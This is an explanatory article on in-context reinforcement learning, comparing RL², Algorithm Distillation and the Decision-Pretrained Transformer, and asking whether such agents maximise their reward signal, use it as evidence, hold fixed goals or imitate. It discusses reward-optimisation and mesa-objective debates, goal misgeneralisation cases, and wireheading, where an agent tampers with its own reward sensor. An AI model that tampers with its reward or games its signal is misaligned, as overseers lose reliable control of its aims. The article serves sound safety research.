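# Do agents trained for in-context reinforcement learning follow the reward they are shown, or pursue goals of their own?

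## How reward becomes something the agent reads

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. Ordinarily, a training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the agent's weights, the numbers inside its neural network, and once training stops the agent acts without seeing any reward. An agent trained for in-context reinforcement learning receives the reward as an input, alongside what it observes. It improves at an unfamiliar task by using a growing record of past observations, actions and rewards, while its weights stay fixed. Such an agent might pursue the number it reads, use it as a clue about the task, or have an aim that would stay the same if the number changed. Which of these it does is a question that hardly comes up for ordinary agents, and the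 answer depends partly on how people build the agent.

### Policies with and without a reward input

Researchers usually write a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function R(s, a) that assigns a number to taking action a in state s. The agent acts in episodes of limited length. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

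G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Reward is part of the return, but it is not an input to the policy π(a | s). For example, a policy that learned to walk to the north-east corner of a room because the reward was there would keep walking north-east even if someone later moved the reward to the south-west corner. Only further training would change that.

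An in-context agent has a policy of the form π(aₜ | hₜ), where hₜ is the history

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, o₁, a₁, r₁, …, oₜ)

and each o is an observation, which may reveal only part of the state. Two histories can now match in every observation and action, differ in their rewards, and lead to different behaviour. The same frozen network could walk to the north-east corner, collect nothing, and try somewhere else. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, explain why designers include the reward. The agent does not know which task it faces, and an unknown task usually comes with an unknown reward function, so the agent needs some observation that carries information about that function.

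A network that is given a history does not necessarily use it. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) proposes a counterfactual test that holds the current observation fixed, swaps in a different valid history, and checks whether the action probabilities move in the direction the new history supports. A transformer that ignores its history fails this test, however much reward data the history contains.

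### The outer loop and the inner loop

A network learns to use its history through meta-training, which is training across many tasks so that it can adapt to new ones. The training program draws a task, lets the agent interact with it for one or more episodes (together called a trial), adjusts the weights, and draws another task. The process that changes the weights is called the outer loop, and the agent's adaptation within a single task is called the inner loop.

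Beck and colleagues illustrate the division with a robot cook. The outer loop runs in many training kitchens and gives the robot general habits of cooking and searching. The inner loop runs in a customer's kitchen, and there the robot has to find out where the household keeps its pots.

Some meta-learning methods also change weights in the inner loop, by taking a few gradient steps on data from the new task. Run and Ding don't count these as in-context reinforcement learning, which requires the agent to adapt through its context alone. Beck and colleagues note that a robot that learns by gradient steps may touch a hot stove several times before its gradient estimate is good enough to stop it, while one that adapts through its history can stop after the first burn. However, the second robot is likely to struggle with a skill unlike anything in its training.

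### RL²: a recurrent network trained on reward

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) present essentially the same design. Both use a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next. In *RL²*, the input at each step combines the current state, the last action, the reward that followed it, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The network then updates its hidden state and outputs a probability for each action. The hidden state persists across all the episodes of a trial and resets when a new task begins.

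The outer loop is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the weights to increase expected discounted reward over the whole trial. Because it scores the whole trial instead of a single episode, it can reinforce exploration that nobody programmed, since early steps spent identifying the task can lead to more reward later. At test time, the experimenters freeze the weights, and only the hidden state changes. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight updates as slow learning and the changing hidden state as fast adaptation.

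Both teams tested their agents on multi-armed bandits, in which each arm, like a slot machine, pays out at its own unknown rate. The agent has a limited number of pulls to find a good arm and use it. With ten arms and 100 pulls, the agent built by Duan and colleagues collected 83.5 units of reward on average, compared with 49.9 for random pulling and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a hand-designed method with strong optimality guarantees. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the agent collected less than the Gittins index, 438.9 compared with 463.7. The same network closed that gap when the team trained it to copy the Gittins index's choices, so the shortfall came from the outer loop's algorithm rather than from what the network could represent.

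### A few pulls of a two-armed bandit

The simplest experiment by Wang and colleagues is a bandit task with two arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the program draws new probabilities for both arms, uniformly between 0 and 1, at the start of each 100-pull episode. At each pull, the network reads its last action, the last reward and the number of the pull. After 20,000 training episodes, the team set the learning rate to zero and tested the agent on 300 new episodes.

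Suppose that in one of the new episodes the left arm gives a reward with probability 0.3 and the right arm with probability 0.8. The agent isn't shown these probabilities. The table below shows an invented but plausible start to the episode. Its last two columns give the reward probabilities that an ideal statistician, starting with no preference between the arms, would estimate after each pull.

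| Pull | Last action and reward in the input | Arm pulled | Reward | Estimate for left | Estimate for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | left | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | left, 0 | right | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | right, 1 | right | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 4 | right, 1 | right | 0 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

The network does not have to compute these fractions, as long as its hidden state leads to similar choices. After the fourth pull the latest reward is 0, but a well-trained agent would probably pull right again, because the right arm's estimate is still well above the left's after one failure. If the first pull had given a reward of 1 instead of 0, the estimate for the left arm would have been 2/3, and an agent with the same weights would probably have pulled left again.

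Researchers often score such runs by regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Wang and colleagues compute it from the arms' true average rewards. The first pull adds 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 to the regret. The fourth pull adds nothing, even though it returned no reward, because the right arm was still the better choice.

### Reward input and credited reward

During meta-training, the system uses each reward in a run like this one in two ways. The network receives the 1 from the second pull as part of its input at the third pull, and this is called the reward input. The same 1 also counts toward the return that the outer loop uses to compute its change to the weights, and in that role it is called the credited reward. Wang and colleagues describe the reward information as going "in parallel" to the network and to the algorithm that tunes it. Once the weights are frozen,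 there is no credited reward. An experimenter may still add up the rewards to grade the agent, but the total no longer changes anything inside it.

The two numbers are normally equal in RL², though nothing in the design requires it. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, separated them on purpose. They set aside some episodes of each trial for exploration. The network read the rewards from these episodes as usual, but the outer loop counted them as zero:

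R = Σⱼ γʲ rⱼ χⱼ

where χⱼ is 0 during an exploration episode and 1 otherwise. The agent could therefore learn from an early reward without getting credit for earning it. The team tried this variant, E-RL², on Krazy World, a grid of coloured tiles whose effects change from task to task, and it reached the best final score of the four methods compared. Plain RL² did comparatively poorly. When the researchers looked at its runs, they saw the agent find a single goal square and then stop exploring.

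Practical constraints can also make the credited reward differ from the reward the agent reads. A robot maker might fit its laboratory kitchens with costly sensors that detect scratched counters and water damage, and use their readings as credited reward, even though customers' kitchens will have no such sensors. Beck and colleagues describe methods for this case that remove the reward input entirely. The agent must then rely on other observations that correlate with reward, and the methods assume that it can identify the task from these alone. In a milder version, the outer loop credits frequent, detailed rewards while the agent reads only occasional ones.

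In plain RL², the reward the agent reads as input equals the reward used to train it at every step of training, so we cannot tell from good performance there which of the two the agent's behaviour would follow if they differed.

### Algorithm Distillation: imitating a learner

An agent can also learn to use rewards from its context without any outer loop that maximises reward. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, began by running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on many separate tasks. They saved each run's full learning history, from the clumsy first episodes to the competent last ones. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the source algorithm's next action from the observations, actions and rewards that came before it. The loss is the negative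 log-likelihood of those actions:

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

summed over time steps and tasks, where θ stands for the transformer's weights and hₜ₋₁ for the history up to the previous step. The loss is small when the transformer gives high probability to what the source algorithm actually did.

The method depends on the source improving. To predict the source's next action well, the transformer has to work out from the record how far the source has progressed and what slightly better behaviour comes next. The context must span several episodes for any improvement to show. In a comparison, a transformer trained only on the behaviour of experts that had finished learning did badly on a bandit task.

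During testing, the weights are fixed and the context starts empty. As the agent acts, its observations, actions and rewards fill the context. One of the test environments, Dark Room, is a nine-by-nine grid in which the agent knows its coordinates but cannot see the goal. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so it can learn where the goal is only from reward. Laskin and colleagues found that the distilled agent improved in context and needed less experience than the algorithm that had generated its training data.

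### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer: predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the learner and supplied the right answer directly. Their transformer receives a record D of interactions with some task, each entry holding a state, an action, the next state and the reward, together with a query state in which it must choose. The training target a* is the optimal action for that task in that state. The loss for one example is

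−log M_θ(a* | s_query, D)

where M_θ is the transformer's probability for the action, and training applies it to records of every length up to a maximum. The record itself need not show good behaviour; random actions will do.

Lee and colleagues generated five-armed bandit problems with noisy payouts and records of up to 500 pulls. They trained the transformer to predict the arm with the highest true average, even when luck had made another arm look better in the record. At test, again with no change to the weights, the transformer can work from a fixed record or start with an empty one and add each new action and reward. When it started with an empty record, it performed about as well as standard exploration algorithms, although it had not been trained to explore. It tries several arms early on because a short record leaves its predictions spread across them, and it chooses by sampling from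 those predictions.

Both of these transformers are trained to predict actions, and neither is reinforced for obtaining reward. Algorithm Distillation's target is the source algorithm's next action, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer's is the best action. Reward still shapes both targets, because the source algorithm learned from it and the reward function determines which action is best. But the transformers receive reward only as numbers in their context.

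How the network uses that number is harder to establish. Lee and colleagues proved that under idealised conditions their method amounts to posterior sampling, in which an agent draws a guess about the task in proportion to its probability given the evidence, then acts as if the guess were true. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this on trained models in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* In the bandits they used, a posterior sampler should give the same action probabilities for any two records with the same summary statistics, such as two records that differ only in order. The trained models consistently failed to do this, even when they performed much like a true posterior sampler. Good performance is therefore weak evidence about how a network processes its rewards.

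### Scores in a language model's prompt

A person or program can also give a language model rewards by writing its earlier attempts and their scores into the prompt and asking for another attempt. Run and Ding treat such systems as bridge cases, which count as in-context reinforcement learning only when the feedback affects later actions in a repeated decision process, so a chatbot that only remembers a conversation does not qualify. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) reports that tests of leading language models on bandits and similar problems have often found brittle or inconsistent exploration. The paper's remedy is to meta-train the language model itself across episodes.

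## Four accounts of what the agent is doing, and how to tell them apart

AI safety researchers disagree about whether training produces agents that want reward. A frozen network can appear to want it when it pulls one arm, reads a reward of 0 and moves to the other arm. The answer matters because an agent that seeks a high number for its own sake might find ways to get it without doing its task. The disagreement began with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent never reads its reward, and some of the arguments change when the agent does read it.

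### Turner and Gwern on whether reward is the goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes a policy without becoming the policy's aim. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts a piece of trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as one that makes the robot grab trash when it sees any. Because these computations are about trash and not the button, the robot has no reason to seize the button, even if it later works out what the button does. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. Turner expects that reinforcement learning will not usually produce such an agent.

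Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red things. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced humans who mostly pursue other things. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the post to model-free policy-gradient algorithms, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which make actions that led to reward more probable without building a model of the environment to plan with.

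The writer Gwern objects that even this limited thesis fails, because a policy-gradient algorithm can train a network that runs a different algorithm inside it. Gwern compares two networks that REINFORCE trains to choose between two arms. One takes no input and learns that the left arm gives a reward of 1. If someone swaps the arms after training, it keeps choosing left. The other is recurrent and reads its past rewards. After a swap, it chooses the wrong arm perhaps five times and then switches, with no change to its weights. According to Gwern, this network has learned how often swaps happen. Each reward of 0 makes it more probable that a swap has occurred, until the other arm has the higher expected reward. On this view, the outer algorithm has trained an inner algorithm that does optimise reward, as in RL².

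Turner partly answers this by granting that a system optimises reward if it works mainly by explicit search for actions that score well on an explicit reward criterion, but denying that a high score in training shows that a network works this way. Gwern's example doesn't show this either, because the arm that displays a 1 is always the arm that the task calls for. The recurrent network therefore never has to choose between reward and the task, and Turner's definition depends on that choice. Gwern also points out that the trained network could be replaced by a one-line rule that repeats the last action if past rewards add up to more than some threshold and otherwise switches. This rule doesn't predict reward. The switching shows that the network's behaviour depends on its reward input, which is more than Turner's robot example would suggest, but it doesn't show how the network uses that input.

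Much of the remaining disagreement is about how closely reward tracks the task during training. In the comments on Turner's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that training will tend to favour systems that choose whatever they expect to be rewarded, because a system that understands the world well will score higher that way than by trying to complete the task. Steve Byrnes replied that if reward and task completion coincide in the agent's early experience, it might come to favour either one, or both. Lukas Finnveden thought this was plausible if the two coincide almost everywhere, but less so if they keep differing slightly. For example, when human raters assign the reward, an agent can nearly always do a little better by predicting what the rater will like. Byrnes answered that other pressures in training could outweigh a small advantage.

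Turner's argument is weaker for agents that read their reward. The robot had no computations about reward for the button to strengthen, but a network that can find the goal only by reading rewards must have them, and the outer loop strengthens them whenever they help. In 2025, Turner conceded that language models might similarly learn to think about reward from their training text, before reinforcement begins, and that reinforcement could then strengthen those thoughts. However, a computation can take reward as input without aiming for high reward.

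### Objectives in the weights and objectives in the input

Chris van Merwijk commented on Turner's post that he thought its basic claim was already in a paper he had co-authored, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the base objective, which a training process uses to choose between networks, from the mesa-objective, which a trained network may use to choose between actions. A network has a mesa-objective only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well. They name RL² and the similar work by Wang and colleagues as the meta-learning research closest to producing such networks.

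Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a network could come to contain information about the base objective. Training can build the objective into the weights, so that the network pursues it directly. Or the information can arrive through the network's input while it runs, in which case the network may represent the objective accurately as a fact about its situation without adopting it as an aim. They also describe a combination, in which training builds into the weights an objective that "points to" the information in the input, something like "pursue whatever objective the input describes".

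In-context reinforcement learning forces some of this division on the designer. In Dark Room, for example, the weights can't store the hidden goal's position, because it changes from task to task. They can still store how the agent uses its rewards. The agent might tend to seek the goal square and use reward to find it, or it might tend to make the reward number high and go to the goal square to do that, and either tendency would take it to the same place.

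The weights can also store facts about rewards without making them goals. Hubinger and colleagues note that training can put information about the base objective into a network as a prior over tasks (its expectations about which tasks are likely) without directly affecting what the network pursues. For example, a bandit agent's weights might encode how often arms give a reward or how reliable the displayed numbers are. They also suggest that training might favour an objective that points to the input, because the environment then supplies part of the description and the weights have less to store. The drawback is that the network has to spend time in every run finding out what the objective is.

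An experimenter who only watches behaviour can't see any of this directly. The paper defines a system's behavioural objective as the objective its behaviour appears to optimise. By this definition even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. The four accounts below therefore describe what an agent's behaviour depends on, without requiring the agent to search through plans or represent a goal.

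### The four accounts

A signal maximiser acts to make its reward input as high as possible, by any means. It may learn a lot about the task, but it does the task only because doing so raises that input. This is the in-context version of Turner's reward optimizer.

An evidence user treats the reward input as information about which task it is in, and then does what that task calls for. It uses the number as a cook uses a thermometer reading, without aiming for a high value. The idea that meta-training produces agents that handle evidence well has good theoretical support. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) reviewed the theory of meta-training agents with memory and described the resulting agents as behaving as if they had a probabilistic model of the task.

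*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on problems with a known ideal solution, including two-armed bandits. A Bayes-optimal agent makes the best possible use of its evidence given the range of tasks. In these bandits, it needs to remember only how many successes and failures each arm has produced. The team trained recurrent networks on 20-pull episodes and found that they collected almost exactly as much reward as the ideal agent. They then trained two small networks to translate between the ideal agent's memory and the recurrent network's hidden state, one in each direction. The translated states led to similar choices, which suggests that the two agents perform similar computations. Matching the states was a weak test by itself, because the translation often fitted an untrained network about as well.

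These results show that a recurrent network can weigh rewards properly, but not that it is an evidence user in the sense used here. The reward input equalled the credited reward, so a signal maximiser would have had the same memory and made the same pulls.

An agent with a standing goal has an aim fixed in its weights that steers its behaviour whatever the reward input is. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the red objects instead. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced a milder case in a grid world where agents earned 1 for collecting an apple and lost 1 for colliding with a monster. Shields gave no reward but protected against monsters. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were nearly always present.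 When the team ran it for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not do this, because they had experienced a world without monsters. An in-context agent could acquire a standing goal in the same way if some feature stayed fixed across all its training tasks.

An imitator continues the behaviour in its context, whether that behaviour is its own or another agent's. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes imitation from reinforcement learning when a language model reads its earlier attempts and their scores. If the model learns from reward, it should repeat high-scoring attempts more often and low-scoring ones less often, and flipping the scores should eliminate its improvement. If it imitates, it should become more likely to repeat any attempt placed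 in its context, whatever the score. The paper's results mostly favour imitation. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues instead that the only plausible explanation for improvement in context is that the network runs a reinforcement learning algorithm as it processes its input.

An agent can be an imitator in this sense however it was trained, and training by imitation does not always produce one. In Algorithm Distillation, the transformer learns to copy a source algorithm that responded to reward, so it has to respond to reward too. It could do so as an evidence user, in which case it would sometimes avoid the actions most common in its context.

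### What each account predicts

For each account, the table gives the behaviour to expect from an agent that fits that account alone. "Identified" means the agent has received enough reward to work out its task.

| Account | Reward removed before the task is identified | Reward removed after the task is identified | Reward flipped | Agent could set the number itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal maximiser | Looks for anything that might produce a high number | Leaves the task if something else might produce a high number | Chooses whatever displays high numbers | Sets it as high as possible |
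| Evidence user | Relies on its prior and on other clues | Continues the task, unless it reads the missing reward as failure | Depends on how reliable rewards were in training | Does the task, provided it treats a number it set itself as uninformative |
| Standing goal | No change | No change | No change | Ignores the number, unless changing it serves the goal |
| Imitator | Continues the behaviour in its context | Continues the behaviour in its context | Continues the behaviour in its context | Sets it only if the context contains examples of doing so |

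How an agent responds to losing its reward depends on how the experimenter removes it. If the experimenter replaces every reward with 0, a bandit agent receives the same input as it would after a run of failed pulls. An evidence user that had settled on the better arm would become less confident in it and try the other, as would a signal maximiser. If the experimenter leaves the entry blank, and the agent has met blanks in training, an evidence user has no reason to switch arms. If the agent has never met a blank, none of the accounts is much help in predicting what the network will do, because the input is unlike anything in its training.

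Suppose an agent has pulled the right arm 30 times and keeps pulling it after the experimenter hides the reward. A standing goal would explain this if training had given the agent a fixed preference for the right arm. Imitation would also explain it, because the agent would be continuing a record of 30 right-arm pulls. An evidence user would carry on too, having already worked out which arm is better. The unchanged behaviour therefore shows only that the agent did not need further reward at that point.

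Hiding the rewards from the first pull onward helps identify the evidence user, which should then do no better than its prior and any other clues allow. To tell a standing goal from imitation, the experimenter also has to change the behaviour in the record. If the record shows 30 pulls of the left arm, with the rewards still hidden, the imitator should pull left and an agent with a standing preference for the right arm should pull right.

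Shah and colleagues report an experiment that changes the behaviour in the context but keeps the reward accurate. They used an agent from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022). The agent moves through a simulated landscape and has to discover the correct order in which to visit coloured spheres. It receives a reward of +1 for each correct sphere and −1 for each incorrect one. With five spheres, a random guess at the order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. During training, a scripted expert that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the expert and to repeat the route after the expert had left.

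Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent observed its past rewards, so it had the information that its route was wrong. It kept following the anti-expert, collected repeated penalties, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. A signal maximiser would have left the anti-expert, and so would an evidence user that gave the penalties much weight. The result also rules out a standing goal of visiting the spheres in a particular order, because the agent's route changed with its partner. One could still describe the agent as having a standing goal of following its partner, which in this experiment is equivalent to imitation.

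On a more charitable reading, the agent does use evidence but has learned to trust its partner almost completely. The scripted expert was always right about the order, so the agent had little chance in training to learn what to do when its partner and its rewards disagreed. Such an agent would also need many penalties before it stopped following. Training with a wider range of partners, as Shah and colleagues describe, would help on either reading.

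### A bandit with flipped rewards

The flipped column of the table is where the evidence user's behaviour depends most on its training, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that one of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.9, the other pays 1 with probability 0.1, and both otherwise pay 0. The agent doesn't know which arm is the good one, and before the first pull each is equally likely to be. During training, the environment flipped each displayed reward with probability f, turning a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1, but the outer loop credited the agent with the true payout. The agent now pulls arm A and sees a 0.

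If A is the good arm, a displayed 0 can come about in two ways. Either A really paid 0 and the display was accurate, or A paid 1 and the display was flipped:

P(0 | A good) = 0.1 × (1 − f) + 0.9 × f = 0.1 + 0.8f

If A is the bad arm, the same reasoning gives

P(0 | A bad) = 0.9 × (1 − f) + 0.1 × f = 0.9 − 0.8f

Both possibilities started with probability 0.5, so Bayes' rule gives

P(A good | 0) = P(0 | A good) / [P(0 | A good) + P(0 | A bad)] = 0.1 + 0.8f

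because the two terms in the denominator add up to 1. The next table applies this to three flip rates. It also shows how often each arm displays a 1, which is what a signal maximiser cares about.

| Flips in training | Probability that A is good after one 0 | Good arm displays 1 | Bad arm displays 1 | Evidence user's next pull | Signal maximiser's next pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 90% | 10% | B | B |
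| 40% | 0.42 | 58% | 42% | B | B |
| 80% | 0.74 | 26% | 74% | A | B |

With no flips, the 0 is strong evidence against A, and both agents move to B. With 40% flips, the 0 is weak evidence. It would take seven zeros in a row from A to make the agent as doubtful about A as one zero does with no flips. But the single 0 still counts against A, so both agents still choose B.

With 80% flips, a displayed 0 usually means that the true reward was 1. The evidence user stays with A, where its expected true reward is 0.69, compared with 0.31 for B. The signal maximiser chooses the arm more likely to display a 1 on the next pull. That arm is B, with a probability of 0.62 compared with 0.38 for A, even though B is probably the bad arm. Over more pulls, the evidence user settles on the arm that displays 0 more often, and the signal maximiser settles on the other. Neither gains from exploring first, because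 exactly one arm is good and pulling either is equally informative.

In this bandit, the two agents favor different arms only if the reward input differed from the credited reward more often than it matched during training. At 40% flips, the input is often wrong, but the arm with the higher displayed average is still the better arm. At exactly 50%, each arm displays a 1 half the time, and the input carries no information. An evidence user trained at that rate would ignore the input, and an experimenter who then flipped or removed it might mistake the agent for one with a standing goal.

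How an evidence user responds to flipped rewards depends on how often rewards were flipped in training. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain those situations were. An evidence user trained without flips would therefore keep treating every displayed reward as accurate, even if an experimenter began to flip all of them at test time. It would move to the arm that displays high numbers and collect the low payouts, and so would a signal maximiser. An experimenter who sees a plain RL² agent follow flipped rewards to the bad arm can therefore rule out a pure standing goal and pure imitation, but can't tell whether the agent is an evidence user or a signal maximiser.

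Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general version of this result. They compare an agent that maximises its observed reward with one that uses the observed reward to learn a true utility function, which assigns a value to each state of the world. The reward maximiser values an action a by

V_RL(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r

where B(s | a) is its probability that the action leads to state s, B(r | s) is its probability of then observing reward r, and the sum runs over all states and rewards. The agent that learns a utility function values the action by

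V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

where C(u | s, r) is its probability that u is the true utility function, given the state and the reward, and the sum also runs over all candidate functions. If the agent takes each reward at face value, so that observing r in state s means that the state is worth r, then the average of u(s) over the remaining candidates is simply r. The two formulas become equal for every action. The equality holds even for an action that alters the agent's own reward sensor, so an evidence user of this kind would be just as willing to tamper with its reward as a signal maximiser. For the two to behave differently, the evidence user must be able to recognise that some readings are not to be trusted.

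## When training makes an agent depend on the reward signal, and when it learns to ignore it

An agent can pursue or learn from its reward input only if training has taught its network to use that input. Training may not teach this if the agent scores just as well without using the reward.

### When reading the reward helps

Suppose a designer trains an agent in dark rooms, with the goal in the north-east corner of most rooms and in the south-west corner of a small fraction p of them. An agent that ignores its rewards does best by always walking north-east, and misses the goal in a fraction p of rooms. An agent that reads its rewards can walk north-east, find that no reward arrives, and cross to the other corner. The advantage of reading the reward shrinks as p falls and disappears when p is zero. It also disappears, whatever p is, if a lamp by the door shows which corner holds the goal.

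More generally, let J be the average credited reward that a policy earns over the training tasks. The most that an agent can gain from its reward input is

Δ = max J(policies that read observations, actions and rewards) − max J(policies that read observations and actions only)

Δ is never negative, because a policy that receives rewards is free to ignore them. It is positive only if the rewards give the agent information that helps it earn credited reward and that its observations and actions do not already provide. When Δ is zero, the outer loop gives no advantage to networks that read the reward. When Δ is positive but small, imperfect training may fail to produce a policy that uses the rewards. Laskin and colleagues applied a version of this condition when choosing test environments, requiring that the agent could not easily infer the task from its observations.

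This condition is stricter than the usual requirements for an agent to adapt in context. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, lists four: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with past actions, a memory, and a distribution of tasks. The post argues that most reinforcement learning meets all four by default. Even a single maze becomes a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from a random position. But an agent that can see its position does not need a reward to learn where it started. Many agents with memory may therefore adapt in context without depending on the reward number.

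### The memorisation problem

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) studied the same failure in supervised learning in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*. Each task there comes with a few labelled examples instead of a record of rewards. In one experiment, a network has to predict from a picture how far an object has turned from its standard orientation. That orientation differs between objects, and for a new object the network can find it only from the examples. The team trained on 50 objects, and a network can store all 50 orientations in its weights, recognise each object, and answer without using the examples. It then has no way to work out the standard orientation of an object it hasn't seen.

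The team tested a type of network called a conditional neural process, which takes its examples as input and keeps its weights fixed, much as an in-context agent does. On 15 new objects, its mean squared error was 8.48. Adding a penalty on the information stored in part of the weights, so that the network had to get more from the examples, reduced the error to 2.89. The networks that memorised had lower training error than the ones that used their examples, so good training scores did not reveal the problem.

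A second experiment isolates the cause. The network learned to fit sine waves of different heights accurately from a few points. Yin and colleagues then added an input that identified the height of each training wave. The network stopped using the points, although they were as informative as before. When the extra input was random at test, the network's error was about 0.9, compared with about 0.1 for a network trained with the penalty.

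Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as

I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0

where ŷ is the network's prediction, D is the set of examples, x is the input it must label and θ stands for the weights. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that once the input and the weights are fixed, changing the examples doesn't change the prediction.

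Designers of image-classification tasks usually avoid memorisation by shuffling the labels between tasks, so that no fixed rule can solve them all. One test without shuffling used handwritten characters, with 20 possible labels and one example of each. A standard method that adapts by gradient steps labelled 7.8% of new characters correctly, where guessing would give 5%. Adding the penalty raised this to 83.3%.

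Shuffling labels corresponds, for an in-context agent, to changing which behaviour earns reward while keeping the agent's observations the same. Bandit tasks do this because the arms look the same in every episode and only their payouts differ. A kitchen robot that always earns reward for cooking does not get this variation, no matter how many kitchens it trains in.

### What each training method selects for

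Δ applies directly to RL², whose outer loop scores credited reward. The other two methods score predictions of actions, so what matters for them is whether rewards improve those predictions. For the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the benefit has an exact form. Let D be the full record, D₀ the same record without its rewards r, s the query state and a* the best action. Reading the rewards lowers the smallest achievable loss by

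H(a* | s, D₀) − H(a* | s, D) = I(a*; r | s, D₀)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the best action. If the record comes from random pulls of a bandit, D₀ is a list of random arms and gives no clue about which arm is best. The rewards then supply all the useful information, so the transformer has to read them even though its training never scored it for obtaining any.

Lee and colleagues found that a transformer depended strongly on the reward signal in a dark room of 100 squares, with 80 squares used as goals in training and 20 held out. Given records of random movement that had earned an average total reward of 1.1, the transformer earned an average of 61.5 on the held-out goals. If a record contained a step onto the goal, the transformer took a direct path there.

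Lee and colleagues also trained a version on records that mixed in varying amounts of expert behaviour, so the actions in a record also gave a clue to the best arm. This version behaved much like a lower confidence bound algorithm, which penalises arms with few pulls and so tends to choose the arms that appear most often in the record. If every recorded action were optimal, an agent could choose perfectly by copying the record, without using the rewards.

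In Algorithm Distillation, too, a transformer can often predict the next action without using the rewards, because the source algorithm's past actions already reflect them. If the source has pulled arm 7 for its last 20 turns, it will probably pull arm 7 again. The rewards matter most when the source is about to switch arms.

| Method | What training scores | What could replace the reward input |
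|---|---|---|
| RL² | Credited reward over the whole trial | A fixed habit that earns almost as much |
| Algorithm Distillation | Probability given to the source's next action | The pattern in the source's earlier actions |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Probability given to the best action | Expert actions in the record |

Laskin and colleagues showed how much it matters that the training data include the source agent's learning. They filled transformers' contexts with the behaviour of partly trained agents in Dark Room. A transformer trained by Algorithm Distillation improved on every one of these agents until it was nearly optimal. One trained only on expert behaviour improved slightly and then stayed close to the level of the behaviour in its context, as an imitator would.

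### A bandit with the good arms reversed

Laskin and colleagues also tested what happens when the usual location of the reward changes, using a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. During training, the reward was more likely to be under the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, and at test the same was true of the even-numbered arms. The training data for Algorithm Distillation came from the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, which favours arms that have given high rewards or that it has rarely tried.

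Both Algorithm Distillation and RL² learned in context when the test tasks resembled the training tasks. On the reversed tasks, Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as its source algorithm, but RL² failed to adapt. Giving RL² a transformer instead of a recurrent network generally didn't help, so the type of network is unlikely to explain the difference.

A strong but reasonable expectation that the best arm is odd doesn't explain it either. Suppose that one arm pays with probability 0.9 and the other nine with probability 0.1, and that an ideal statistician initially gives each of the five even arms a 1% chance of being the best. Three payouts in a row from one even arm would multiply the odds in its favour by 9³ = 729 and raise its probability to 88%. A run of failures on the odd arms would also shift the statistician towards the even ones, and 100 pulls leave plenty of time for both.

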